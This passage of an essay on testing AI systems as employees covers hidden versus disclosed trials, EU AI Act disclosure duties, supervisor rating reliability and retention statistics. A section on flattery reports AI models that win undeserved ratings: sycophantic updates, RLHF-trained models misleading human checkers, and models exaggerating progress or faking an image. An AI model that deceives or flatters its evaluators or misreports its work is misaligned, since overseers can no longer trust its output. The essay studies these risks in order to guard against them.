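People could not tell from a single message whether a human or an AI had written it, but most recognised the AI after working with it for 40 minutes. The last two rows need some caution, because Ju and Aral counted people who chose the midpoint of the scale as believing that their partner was an AI. This makes people look better at spotting the AI, and worse at recognising a human, than they were.

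Longer contact doesn't always expose an AI. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) concluded that participants largely could not distinguish AI teammates from human ones, and they mistook human teammates for AI in 27.6 percent of cases. Mistaking humans for AI matters in an employment test too, because a supervisor may mark down a human in the comparison group whom they suspect of being an AI.

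The index is very imprecise with few supervisors. For the 100 in the example, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.16 either way. If ten supervisors had answered in the same proportions, the margin would be about 0.50, giving an interval from −0.10 to 0.90. A tester who runs a single trial can ask the owner for a guess, but that guess is almost no evidence of how well the disguise would work elsewhere.

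A high index also doesn't prove that prejudice affected the verdict. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to think that humans made the pictures they like, and warns that ratings and guesses about the source will be linked whichever people are asked for first. A supervisor might correctly guess that a bookkeeper is an AI because the accounts are bad, in which case the poor rating led to the guess.

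Asking supervisors when and why they began to suspect that the worker was an AI can help show whether their suspicion came from the quality of the work or from something else. "It replied at 4 a.m. in the first week" suggests that the blinding failed early for a reason unrelated to quality, while "It forgot the same customer three times" is a complaint about the work. The tester should ask only after the retention decision, since the question could make a supervisor suspicious.

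### Consent and the law

Even a well-meant hidden trial deceives an employer about whom they are trusting with their money. Coworkers and customers may also tell the worker things they would not want a software company to have. Goel's team had approval from the university's ethics board, but their list of unresolved questions still included when researchers may use AI agents without telling people.

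An employer who learns at the end of a three-month trial that the worker is an AI may also be angrier than one who knew from the start. In experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, described in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less after the designers disclosed that they used AI. But the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* adds that being found out later seems to damage trust even more.

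In the European Union, a hidden trial is now probably illegal. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. People must be told no later than the first interaction, so telling the owner at the end of the trial is too late. A tester who builds a disguised worker around another company's model could well count as the provider. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, but a commercial model doing a real firm's books would probably not qualify.

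These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed other parts of the Act but left that date unchanged, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Article 50(2) separately requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Marking also makes blinding harder, because a supervisor with the right software might find the mark in a bookkeeper's report.

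The start date for the Act's stricter rules on AI in employment has moved to 2 December 2027, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. These rules mainly concern AI that selects or evaluates human workers, so they would matter if the tester used an AI judge to rate the human comparison group.

Outside the EU, the rules vary, but using a false identity to get a paid job can be fraud almost anywhere. Clients may also have their own rules. Some of the freelance policies studied in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) ban AI completely, and a hidden AI would break them.

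A more defensible design is to recruit employers who agree beforehand that some of their workers may be AI. An agency could supply both people and AI systems under pseudonyms, as Goel did, and give them the same job titles. It would check the human workers' identities itself, and nobody would appear on video. It could also deliver everyone's finished work at fixed times, such as 10 a.m. and 3 p.m., so that the AI systems would not need to fake human delays. The agency would record how long each task took and report speed separately. Employers would learn which workers were AI after making their retention decisions.

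Consent of this kind weakens the blinding. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people saw identical Airbnb profiles with different stated origins. Saying that AI had written a profile lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Employers who know that their workers include both humans and AIs may likewise try to identify the AIs and penalise anyone they suspect. A long trial might help, since few owners will keep this up for three months while running a business.

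This design also might not satisfy Article 50, because an owner who is told that "some of your workers may be AI" still doesn't know that this particular bookkeeper is one. In the EU, a tester might need a person to relay messages between the AI and the owner, with instructions not to improve them. This would slow the system down, and the tester would have to include the person's role in the log of human help. The legality of the arrangement would still depend on how regulators interpret direct interaction.

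Where the law allows the agreed design, a tester could randomly assign some employers to it and tell the rest which workers are AI. The difference between the two groups' retention rates for the same AI system would estimate how much this knowledge affects retention in that job. If the difference were small for bookkeepers, later trials of bookkeeping systems could tell employers from the first day which workers are AI.

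## Rating the work

Somebody has to judge how well the bookkeeper works, whether or not the owner knows it is an AI. For human workers, this is nearly always a supervisor. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, note that performance ratings are the measure psychologists use most to study how well people work. Most validity figures for hiring tests are also based on these ratings, so a work sample mostly predicts a supervisor's opinion.

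### Why researchers settle for an opinion

Counting a worker's output suits a few jobs, such as ringing up groceries, but most jobs produce nothing so easy to count. Counts seem fairer than a supervisor's opinion, but they can mislead. A salesperson in a rich district may outsell a better colleague in a poor one, and a bookkeeper who enters 300 invoices a day may be entering them wrongly. A supervisor can take the district and the errors into account.

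*Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes the underlying difficulty, which psychologists call the criterion problem. Researchers can check a hiring test against later job performance, but they have no "ultimate" standard for checking the measure of performance itself. Even people who do the same job disagree about what counts as doing it well.

Ratings and counts agree only loosely. In a 1995 meta-analysis, William Bommer and colleagues found a correlation of .39 between them, even after correcting for measurement error. The agreement was closer when both measured the same thing, such as the quantity of work.

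How work is rated can change how well a hiring test appears to predict performance. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (Richardson and Norgate, 2015) cites research on salespeople in which mental ability correlated .40 with supervisors' ratings but only .04 with sales. Supervisors may have given clever people credit they had not earned, or sales may have depended mostly on luck and territory. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations. By contrast, Hoffman, Nathan and Holden (1991) found that ability tests predicted supervisors' ratings and the amount of work done about equally well among 212 maintenance, mechanical and field-service workers.

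### How far two supervisors agree

Researchers usually measure the reliability of ratings by having two supervisors rate the same workers separately and correlating their scores. In *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) found an average correlation of .52 for overall performance. If one supervisor places a worker in the top half of the staff, a second will agree about 67 percent of the time (½ + arcsin(.52)/π), compared with 50 percent by chance.

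Supervisors agree with their own earlier ratings much more than with each other's. According to Salgado and Moscoso, the same 1996 analysis found a correlation of .81 when one supervisor rated the same people on two occasions. Most of the error therefore comes from differences between supervisors, so asking the same supervisor to rate again does little to reduce it.

The .52 estimate comes from 40 studies of 14,650 people, but most of those people were in one study by Hannah Rothstein covering 79 companies. A separate analysis of 19 European studies also found .52. In *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a method that keeps very large studies from dominating and got .65 from 132 samples. They found .57 for managers and .68 for other workers, and advise against using one average for all jobs. For a bookkeeper,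 .68 is probably the better starting point.

Two other factors affect reliability, in opposite directions. Salgado and Moscoso found a reliability of .61 when supervisors gave ratings only for research, but .45 when the company used the ratings for decisions about its staff. A job trial ends in such a decision, so its ratings may be less reliable than the newer average suggests. But reliability estimates are also lowered by range restriction, because people who have kept their jobs differ less in performance. Correcting for this raised the averages for two kinds of rating in Rothstein's study from .51 and .55 to .64 and .69. Performance would vary more in a trial that includes both excellent and hopeless AI systems than in most offices, so supervisors would find it easier to agree.

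Rothstein's results are also mildly encouraging for short trials. The people in that study had been in their jobs from two weeks to more than 20 years. After correction for range restriction, time in the job made almost no difference to how well two raters agreed.

### How much of a rating concerns the worker

The correlation between two supervisors' ratings does not show why they disagree. In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) studied this question in two groups of more than 2,000 managers each. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated every manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. With seven raters per person, the researchers could estimate how much of the variation in scores came from each source.

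| Source of variation in ratings | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's habits | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The rater's own habits therefore influenced the scores more than twice as much as the performance of the person being rated. These figures are not directly comparable with a reliability of .52, which would mean that two supervisors' ratings share about half their variation. They look worse, but Scullen and colleagues examined separate aspects of performance and included raters other than supervisors.

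In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues looked only at supervisors and found a similar pattern in two samples of 392 and 342 workers. More than 49 percent of the variation in ratings was related to the rater, and more than 27 percent reflected a general judgement of the worker. The skill that supervisors were meant to rate accounted for only 1 to 11 percent.

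But some of the disagreement between raters may reflect real differences in how an employee performs across tasks. One supervisor may mostly see the employee with clients, while another sees the same employee organising deliveries. If the employee is charming but disorganised, the two ratings can differ and both be accurate. Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers who count all such differences as error make ratings look less reliable than they are. They cite provisional reliability estimates of about .8 for jobs in which two raters watch the same person do the same work at the same time.

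If supervisors disagree about the same set of accounts, the tester needs better raters or more of them. But if one has seen the accounts and the other has seen how the bookkeeper deals with late-paying customers, averaging their scores would hide a difference the owner ought to know about. The tester should therefore record what each rater observed.

*Selection tests work better than we think they do* draws a more favourable conclusion from the same research. If only a quarter of the variation in ratings reflects performance, a test of ability to do the job could explain little more than that quarter. A work sample with an observed correlation of .26 explains about 7 percent of the variation in ratings, which is more than a quarter of what such a test could explain. This is a fair defence of hiring tests, but it assumes that the test predicts the part of the rating that reflects performance,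 when it could also predict the rater's prejudices.

### Halo

A supervisor who likes one thing about a worker tends to score everything else higher too. The psychologist Edward Thorndike called this the halo effect in 1920. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports Thorndike's figures for 137 aviation cadets, whom one judge had rated on an army scale. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated .58 with ratings of leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. Intelligence and physique are only weakly related, if at all, so the .51 correlation probably reflects the judge's way of rating more than the cadets' actual traits.

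People who are good at one part of a job do tend to be good at the others, although halo exaggerates this in ratings. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies and estimated that halo inflates the correlations between different aspects of performance by 33 percent when supervisors do the rating and 63 percent when peers do. After they removed halo and other errors, a general factor still accounted for 60 percent of the variation.

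A supervisor used to managing people will probably assume that an AI system that does one thing well does other things well too, which may not be true. Clear, courteous emails are modest evidence that a human bookkeeper takes care with the accounts, but nearly all current language models write well, including those that make serious accounting errors. The halo effect could therefore make a supervisor's ratings more misleading for an AI than for a person.

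One remedy is to have different people score different parts of the job. Someone who sees only the accounts can't be influenced by how well the emails are written. This loses some of the supervisor's overall view, so the tester should collect an overall rating separately instead of deriving it from the scores for each part.

### Leniency, and ratings that count

Supervisors are also too generous. A 1992 review by Robert Bretz and colleagues reported that 60 to 70 percent of workers were rated in the top two grades of five-point scales. Equal generosity towards everyone would not change who ranks first, but when nearly everybody scores 4 or 5, the scale can barely separate a good worker from an adequate one.

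Supervisors rate more generously when something depends on the score. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 experiments with 57,775 participants. In each, some raters believed their ratings would affect decisions such as pay, promotion or keeping the job, and others believed the ratings were for research or for developing the employee. Ratings averaged 0.25 standard deviations higher when decisions depended on them, or 0.32 after correcting for error in the ratings. If half the workers would pass on research ratings, a shift of 0.25 would let about 60 percent pass.

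The effect was larger under conditions like those of a job trial. It was 0.41 in real organisations and 0.09 in laboratories, and 0.50 for working managers compared with 0.22 for students. Some of these groups contained only a few studies, and results varied widely between studies, so a tester can't correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount from each score.

Jawahar and Williams list several reasons why managers inflate ratings, including to avoid giving bad news, protect someone's pay rise or encourage a weak performer. Most of these concern a person's feelings or income, so in an open trial a supervisor has less reason to inflate the rating of an AI system than that of the human bookkeeper working beside it. The human would then be rated higher for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work or any dislike of AI. In a hidden trial, the supervisor might inflate both ratings,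 and a mediocre AI system could pass because the supervisor did not want to put someone out of work.

Jawahar and Williams advise researchers to collect separate ratings only for research. They also warn against telling managers that ratings are only for research and then using them to make decisions, which would be dishonest and would work only once. A tester could follow this advice by asking the supervisor for both a confidential rating that the employer never sees and the retention decision. If supervisors often keep workers they privately rate as poor, the tester will learn something about both measures.

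### What averaging several raters can do

A simple way to improve ratings is to ask more people. Suppose each rating consists of the worker's real performance plus an error peculiar to that rater. When the tester averages several ratings, the part due to performance stays the same, while the errors partly cancel out. If one rating has reliability *r*, then performance makes up a share *r* of its variation and error makes up 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* raters divides the error by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

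R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a combined reliability of 1.56 / 2.04, or .76, for three supervisors whose individual ratings each have a reliability of .52. If each has a reliability of .65, the combined reliability is .85.

| Raters | Starting from .45 (ratings used for decisions) | Starting from .52 (1996 average) | Starting from .65 (2024 average) |
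|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .45 | .52 | .65 |
| 2 | .62 | .68 | .79 |
| 3 | .71 | .76 | .85 |
| 5 | .80 | .84 | .90 |

Adding a second rater improves reliability the most, and each further rater adds less. If one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of .52, a tester would need nine supervisors to reach .90.

The formula assumes that all the raters know the work equally well, and few small firms have even two people who do. Asking a director who met the bookkeeper once would add a third score but not much information. It is easier to get more ratings of finished work, because the tester can send the same monthly accounts to any number of outside accountants. Averaging is therefore practical for the accounts, but much less so for behavior that only people in the office can see, such as whether the bookkeeper asks sensible questions.

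### Why averaging leaves shared bias in place

If three supervisors each overrate a worker by half a point for the same reason, their average is also half a point too high, and adding more supervisors with the same bias would not help. Richardson and Norgate cite studies in which taller and better-looking workers got higher ratings. Remote work without video removes those two influences, but others remain, such as a preference for confident prose.

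A shared bias also makes ratings look like more reliable measures of performance than they are. Suppose that real performance accounts for 40 percent of the variation in ratings, an unrelated shared liking for well-written reports accounts for 12 percent, and individual error accounts for the remaining 48 percent. Two supervisors' ratings will correlate at .52 because the supervisors agree about both the performance and the writing, and the correlation alone doesn't show how much of that agreement comes from each.

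With three raters, the error falls from 48 to 16, so the total variation falls from 100 to 68. Reliability rises to 52/68, or .76, as the formula predicts, but performance makes up only 40/68 of the variation, or 59 percent. With an unlimited number of raters, reliability would approach 1, but performance would still make up only 40/52 of the variation, or 77 percent, and the other 23 percent would reflect how much people like the writing.

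The same applies to an automated judge, since ten runs of one model will mostly repeat the same errors. To reduce a shared bias, the tester needs raters who do not share it, or evidence that does not depend on anyone's impression.

### Impression management among people

Many workers try to influence how they are rated, which psychologists call *impression management*. Some tactics are about the worker, such as listing one's achievements. Others, known as *ingratiation*, focus on the person being won over and include flattery, doing favours and agreeing with the boss's opinions.

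Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* found that ingratiation raises performance evaluations a little and liking considerably more. The effect depends on the tactic and how obvious it is. *How Ingratiation Links to Counterproductive Work Behaviors* points out that seeming manipulative can backfire.

Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, combined results from 18 articles covering 8,635 people. Self-promotion had more effect on interview ratings than on job ratings, presumably because a supervisor can compare the claims with months of work. Ingratiation had more effect on job ratings. A long trial therefore offers some protection against self-promotion but not against ingratiation.

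The effects on job ratings are modest. Peck and Levashina cite an earlier meta-analysis in which impression management had a correlation of .47 with interview ratings but only .15 with job performance ratings. With a correlation that low, a worker in the half of the staff that uses more impression management has about a 55 percent chance of being in the better-rated half. Another meta-analysis they cite found a correlation of .21 for ingratiation in real workplaces, but its measure of success combined job ratings with interview ratings and other outcomes.

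Likeable workers may deserve some of the higher ratings they get. A bookkeeper who gets on well with the salesmen will probably get receipts from them sooner. Ratings should reflect such results, but not the supervisor's pleasure at being praised for the new filing system.

### Flattery and confident mistakes from AI

AI systems may be better than people at getting undeservedly high ratings because of how developers train them. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. The model learns to give correct answers if people prefer them, but it also learns to agree with people or sound confident to the extent that they prefer that.

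In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company later explained that small user trials had gone well, although some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had given more weight to the users' reactions than to the experts' unease.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, participants rated flattering answers as higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more. The questions were mostly about personal conflicts, where no answer is plainly correct and a bad one does the rater no immediate harm. An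 employer who loses money through bad advice may rate flattering answers less favorably.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate how accurate a model's answers are, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' work. The training hardly improved the models' performance on the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 points on programming problems.

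Those models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But newer models can still give people false confidence. For example, Fable 5.1 exaggerated its progress, and GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom.

Nobody seems to have measured how much flattery from an AI system raises a supervisor's ratings over a three-month job. The human figure of .15 could be too low for a system trained on the preferences of very many people, or too high if supervisors soon tire of praise in every message. A tester could find out by giving two groups of employers the same AI system and instructing it in one group to avoid compliments and state its doubts plainly. If the system's accounts were equally accurate in both groups, any difference in ratings would come from its manner.

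### Protecting the ratings

The best protection is to check the work itself. For a bookkeeper, the tester could draw 50 entries at random each month and compare them with the original invoices and bank records. The draw should be random because a worker who chooses the examples will choose good ones. Checkers should record the number of errors before reading any of the worker's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might mislead them.

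Some mistakes only come to light later. A payment credited to the wrong account may go unnoticed until a customer complains, and an error in a tax return may take much longer to find. The tester can't delay every retention decision for a year, but can store the three-month ratings and compare them with the mistakes found by month twelve. The comparison also tests the raters. If the hires a supervisor rated highly often turn out to have made mistakes, the tester should give that supervisor's scores less weight in the next trial.

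The people who inherit the work often know most about its quality. An accountant who takes over the books has to understand them and correct any mistakes, and the bookkeeper was not trying to impress that accountant. Peck and Levashina found that impression management in interviews affected observers' ratings less than the ratings given by the person it was aimed at. The software maintainers in METR's study, who rejected many repairs that had passed automated tests, were in a similar position to the accountant. Successors are biased too, because blaming the last person is convenient. They should therefore also assess the human bookkeepers' accounts, without knowing who kept which.

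Raters also need practice with examples. Before the trial, the tester can give everyone the same few sets of accounts with scores that experts have agreed on, and discuss the differences until the raters use the scale similarly. The scale should describe behaviour rather than general traits such as "reliable". For example, a 5 could be reserved for a bookkeeper who notices a missing receipt and asks for it before the month closes, and a 2 for one who notices only when asked.

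Jawahar and Williams found almost no inflation with behavioural scales of this kind (0.03, compared with 0.34 for ordinary rating scales), but only two studies had used them and the difference could be due to chance. Jackson and colleagues point out that even highly trained raters make familiar mistakes under standardised conditions.

The practice examples can also measure how much presentation influences each rater. The tester could include one set of accounts with a serious error and a beautifully written covering note, and another that is correct but has a curt, clumsy note. A rater who prefers the first set should not be the only person judging a language model's work.

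## Using the decision to keep the worker as the pass mark

Mann's test uses the owner's decision to keep the worker as the pass mark, instead of ratings. That decision seems more serious than a score on a form because the owner's money is at stake. But employers also keep some workers they regret hiring, so a single decision to keep a worker is weak evidence of good work. A tester learns more by comparing how often employers keep AI systems and people in the same job.

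### How seldom employers dismiss people on probation

Some of the most detailed figures come from the US federal government, where most new employees serve a year of probation. They have few protections against dismissal during that year and many afterwards, so managers have a strong reason to dismiss poor performers before it ends. Yet in records from 1998 to 2001, agencies removed only 1.6 percent of new employees in their first year, according to *The Probationary Period* (2005) by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. After the first year, the rate fell below 0.5 percent. New supervisors serve a separate probation, which only about 7 in 1,000 failed in fiscal year 2016, according to the board's *Improving Federal Leadership Through Better Probationary Practices*.

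Newer figures are higher but hard to interpret. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, covers 11 agencies that had about 282,000 employees on probation in 2025. About 53,000 of them left. Of those departures, 17.8 percent were involuntary, which amounts to roughly 3 percent of everyone on probation. These figures include layoffs and newly promoted supervisors. The Trump administration also carried out mass dismissals that year, affecting some 25,000 people across the government according to Federal News Network's *Many fired probationary employees have not ‘moved on,’ survey shows* (2026). A judge later ordered agencies to correct their records to show that they had not removed these people for poor performance.

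If employers keep nearly everyone, the decision to keep a worker is weak evidence that the worker does the job well. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new employees do poor work, and that the employer dismisses 16 of those 100. Of the 984 employees who remain, 84 do poor work. That is 8.5 percent, compared with 10 percent of all new employees.

Probation probably removes more poor workers than the dismissal rate shows, because some resign before they are dismissed. Private employers may also dismiss people more readily than the government does. A low dismissal rate can also mean that the employer chose well, since people on probation have already passed the hiring process. Passing that process is weaker evidence of ability for an AI system, which may have passed the same interview without the ordinary abilities that people who pass it usually have.

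Supervisors' answers suggest that good hiring isn't the whole explanation. In late 2004, MSPB asked 575 of them whether they would choose their new employee again, and 11 percent said no or were unsure. Among those who said no, 52 percent still expected to keep the person and 31 percent expected not to. At most a few dozen supervisors said no, so these percentages are rough. The new employees had been in their jobs for more than seven months, so the survey missed anyone dismissed early.

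### Replacement cost and price

The supervisors gave many reasons for keeping people who did poor work or behaved badly. Some said their agency had made dismissal too complicated. Others feared discrimination complaints, or thought they would lose the post if they emptied it. Human resources staff told MSPB that managers mostly wanted "a warm body". Schmidt and Hunter had already suggested that supervisors' reluctance to dismiss marginal workers makes job trials less valid, which may be another reason for the surprisingly low validity of .44.

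Federal agencies also kept employees by default, making them permanent if a supervisor did nothing for a year. Only 5 percent of the surveyed supervisors preferred this system, while 69 percent wanted a supervisor to have to certify employees' work and conduct first. An April 2025 executive order introduced such a requirement, as GAO explains, but the upheaval that year makes its effect hard to judge. Mann's version avoids keeping workers by default because the contract ends unless the employer decides to hire.

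Keeping a mediocre worker can also be sensible. Suppose a bookkeeper costs $4,000 a month and does work worth $4,200 to the firm, while an average replacement would do work worth $4,700 for the same pay. If recruiting and training the replacement costs $8,000, the extra $500 a month takes 16 months to cover that cost. An owner who expects bookkeepers to leave after a year should keep the current one.

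For AI systems, price can matter more than replacement cost. A system that costs $200 a month and does work worth $1,000 leaves the firm $800 better off, while the good bookkeeper leaves it $700 better off ($4,700 minus $4,000). The owner has good reason to keep the system, although its work is worth less than a quarter of the bookkeeper's.

A tester who wants to measure ability should charge employers the normal wage for the AI system. The tester could also promise a free replacement for any worker, human or AI, whom an employer lets go, which would remove most of what the employer would lose by letting a worker go. But a tester who wants to predict economic effects should charge the AI system's actual price, since a low price is a major reason firms buy software.

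### Loyalty to an earlier choice

People tend to stand by their past decisions even when the results are poor, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes a 1988 field study in which David Schoorman asked supervisors in a large public organisation to rate their staff. They gave higher ratings to people they had helped to hire and had wanted than to people they had no part in hiring. They gave lower ratings to people hired against their advice, though this second effect was weaker.

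Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, point out that these supervisors may have been rational. A supervisor who wanted to hire an applicant presumably thought well of that person from the start, and may just have been slow to change that opinion. Schoorman had no independent measure of the work to check this against.

In a laboratory experiment by Angelovski and colleagues, participants playing managers recommended one applicant for a job but also had to supervise someone they had passed over. The employees answered questions about a business case, and the researchers compared the managers' scores for those answers with scores from three outside experts. In all four versions of the experiment, managers either overrated the person they had picked or underrated the one they had rejected. Co-workers also favoured the manager's choice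 in three of the versions, so they did not correct the bias.

Professional basketball offers evidence about decisions that cost real money. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in an annual draft, so an early pick is a larger commitment than a late one. Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, found that teams gave early picks more playing time and kept them longer than their performance justified. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, estimated that first picks played about 638 minutes more in their second season than otherwise similar players picked 29th, and 386 minutes more in their fifth. Few players get more than 3,000 minutes in a season.

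Later studies of playing time found a smaller effect. Camerer and Weber expected it to disappear once they controlled for factors such as the quality of a team's substitutes, scouts' opinions and a player's popularity with fans. They still found it among 229 players from later drafts, but it was about half as strong and did not last. Leeds and colleagues compared players picked just before and just after the points in the draft where a team's commitment jumps, and found little or no effect. University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) reports that among 465 players, higher salaries brought one or two extra minutes a game.

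The effect in basketball therefore seems real but modest. It could be larger in an office, because a coach sees detailed statistics after every game, while the owner of a small firm may have little evidence to check a first impression against.

In a trial, this loyalty could help or harm the AI system. If the owner picked the human bookkeeper from 30 applicants but received the AI system from the tester, the owner has a personal stake only in the human. Both should arrive the same way, for example through an agency that assigns them at random. In a larger firm, a manager who had no part in choosing either could decide whether to keep them.

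### What length of stay can show

Despite these problems, how long workers stay is some evidence of their quality. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used it as the main measure of good hiring at 15 firms. The jobs were simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that labelled each applicant green, yellow or red, but hiring managers could overrule it.

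After the test was introduced, new employees stayed about 25 percent longer. Some managers overruled the test much more often than others, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. When a manager's rate of overruling was one standard deviation higher, that manager's hires stayed about 6 percent less time. If the managers had known something the test missed, the people they hired against its advice should have stayed longer.

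Managers sometimes hired a red applicant first and took a green or yellow one from the same pool in a later month. Hoffman and colleagues found that the greens stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and the yellows roughly 12 percent longer. The managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, but there was no sign of this in the output of 62,427 employees whose work the firms counted. People who stayed longer produced more per hour.

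This is good evidence that length of stay reflects real differences among human workers, at least in jobs where each person works alone on one task. But length of stay depends on workers' decisions as well as employers'. The median completed stay was only 99 days, and new employees spent the first several weeks in paid training, so someone who didn't quit was valuable for that reason alone. Because an AI system never quits, keeping one for a year shows less than keeping a call-centre worker for a year.

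The differences were also small and only became visible across tens of thousands of hires. A tester should likewise rely on the rate at which many employers keep a system, not on one owner's decision.

### Testing whether employers keep AI about as often

An ordinary significance test is designed to detect a difference between two groups. If finding no difference counted as a pass, a developer could pass by running a tiny trial, since ten placements will rarely reveal even a large difference. In a *non-inferiority test*, the tester fixes a margin beforehand, such as 10 percentage points, and the AI system passes only if the data rule out a shortfall that large.

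If the AI system and the human workers really are equally good, the number of placements needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of humans and AI systems that employers keep, and d is the margin. The value of z₁ depends on how often the tester is willing to pass a system that falls short by the full margin, and is 1.645 for a 5 percent risk. The value of z₂ depends on the chance that an equally good system will pass, known as the *power* of the test, and is 0.842 for 80 percent power.

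If employers keep 80 percent of the humans and the margin is 10 percentage points, n is 6.18 × (.16 + .16) / .01, or about 198 placements in each group. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples this to about 792. Even 198 three-month placements add up to almost 50 years of work for one group in one job.

If employers then keep 158 of the 198 humans, the AI system passes only if they keep it in at least 152 of its 198 placements. With 152, the shortfall is 3.0 percentage points, and its upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 9.8. With 151, the upper limit is 10.4 and the system fails. A system only slightly worse than people would therefore often fail. If its true retention rate were 77 percent, the tester would need about 426 placements in each group to give it an 80 percent chance of passing.

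These numbers assume that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same employer tend to be alike, because some employers are strict and others keep everybody. If each employer takes *m* workers and their outcomes correlate at *ρ*, the tester must multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 placements per employer and a correlation of .05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the tester needs 387 placements in each group instead of 198. This applies when each employer gets only humans or only AI systems. If each employer gets ten humans and ten AI systems, a strict employer lowers both groups' rates, and the effect mostly cancels out. The tester would then need slightly fewer than 198 placements in each group, as long as AI suits all the employers about equally well.

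### Choosing the margin when almost everyone is kept

The strictness of a 10-point margin depends on how many people employers dismiss. In the table, everyone who isn't kept counts as dismissed.

| Share of humans kept | Margin | Placements per group | Dismissal rate at the margin, AI against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 points | 198 | 30% against 20% |
| 80% | 5 points | 792 | 25% against 20% |
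| 90% | 10 points | 112 | 20% against 10% |
| 90% | 5 points | 446 | 15% against 10% |
| 98.4% | 1.6 points | 761 | 3.2% against 1.6% |

The last row uses the old federal dismissal rate. At that rate, a system could pass with a 10-point margin even if employers dismissed it about seven times as often as they dismissed people. Ruling out a dismissal rate twice that of people takes about 761 placements in each group.

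Another problem is that lenient employers hide real differences between humans and the AI system. In most experiments this would make a positive result harder to get, but in a non-inferiority test it makes one easier, because the AI system passes when the groups look alike. Suppose attentive employers would keep 80 percent of humans but only 50 percent of copies of a certain AI system. If 70 percent of employers keep everyone without thinking about it, the overall rates become 94 and 85 percent. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 9, which is inside the margin.

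To check whether employers' decisions separate good work from bad, the tester can add a third group of workers known to be poor, such as copies of a much older model. If employers keep the old model almost as often as they keep the humans, a pass for the new model isn't evidence that it does good work. The employers would have to agree to this beforehand, and the tester would have to compensate them for any damage the poor workers cause.

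### Copies of one model

The 198 humans are different people, but the 198 AI systems are probably copies of one model. This isn't a problem if the tester only wants to know how often such employers would keep this version of the model during these three months, because each employer still has different books and makes a separate decision.

Drawing a broader conclusion is a problem because copies with the same weaknesses can all fail together. Suppose the outcomes of copies that run at the same time correlate at .05. By the formula above, the multiplier for 198 copies is 10.85, so they provide only as much information as about 18 independent workers. Adding more copies hardly helps, since even a million would provide no more information than 20 independent workers (1/.05).

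Spreading the start dates over a year would help more, since the copies would face different deadlines and problems. Any report of the result should also include the exact version tested. A claim about AI in general would require trials of several models, preferably from different developers.

### Publishing the rules beforehand

Even an honest tester can turn a failure into a pass by making reasonable decisions after seeing the results. If the upper limit of the shortfall is 10.4 points, a margin of 12 may seem sensible. The tester should therefore publish the margin and the number of placements before the trial starts, along with the model's version, price and permitted help.

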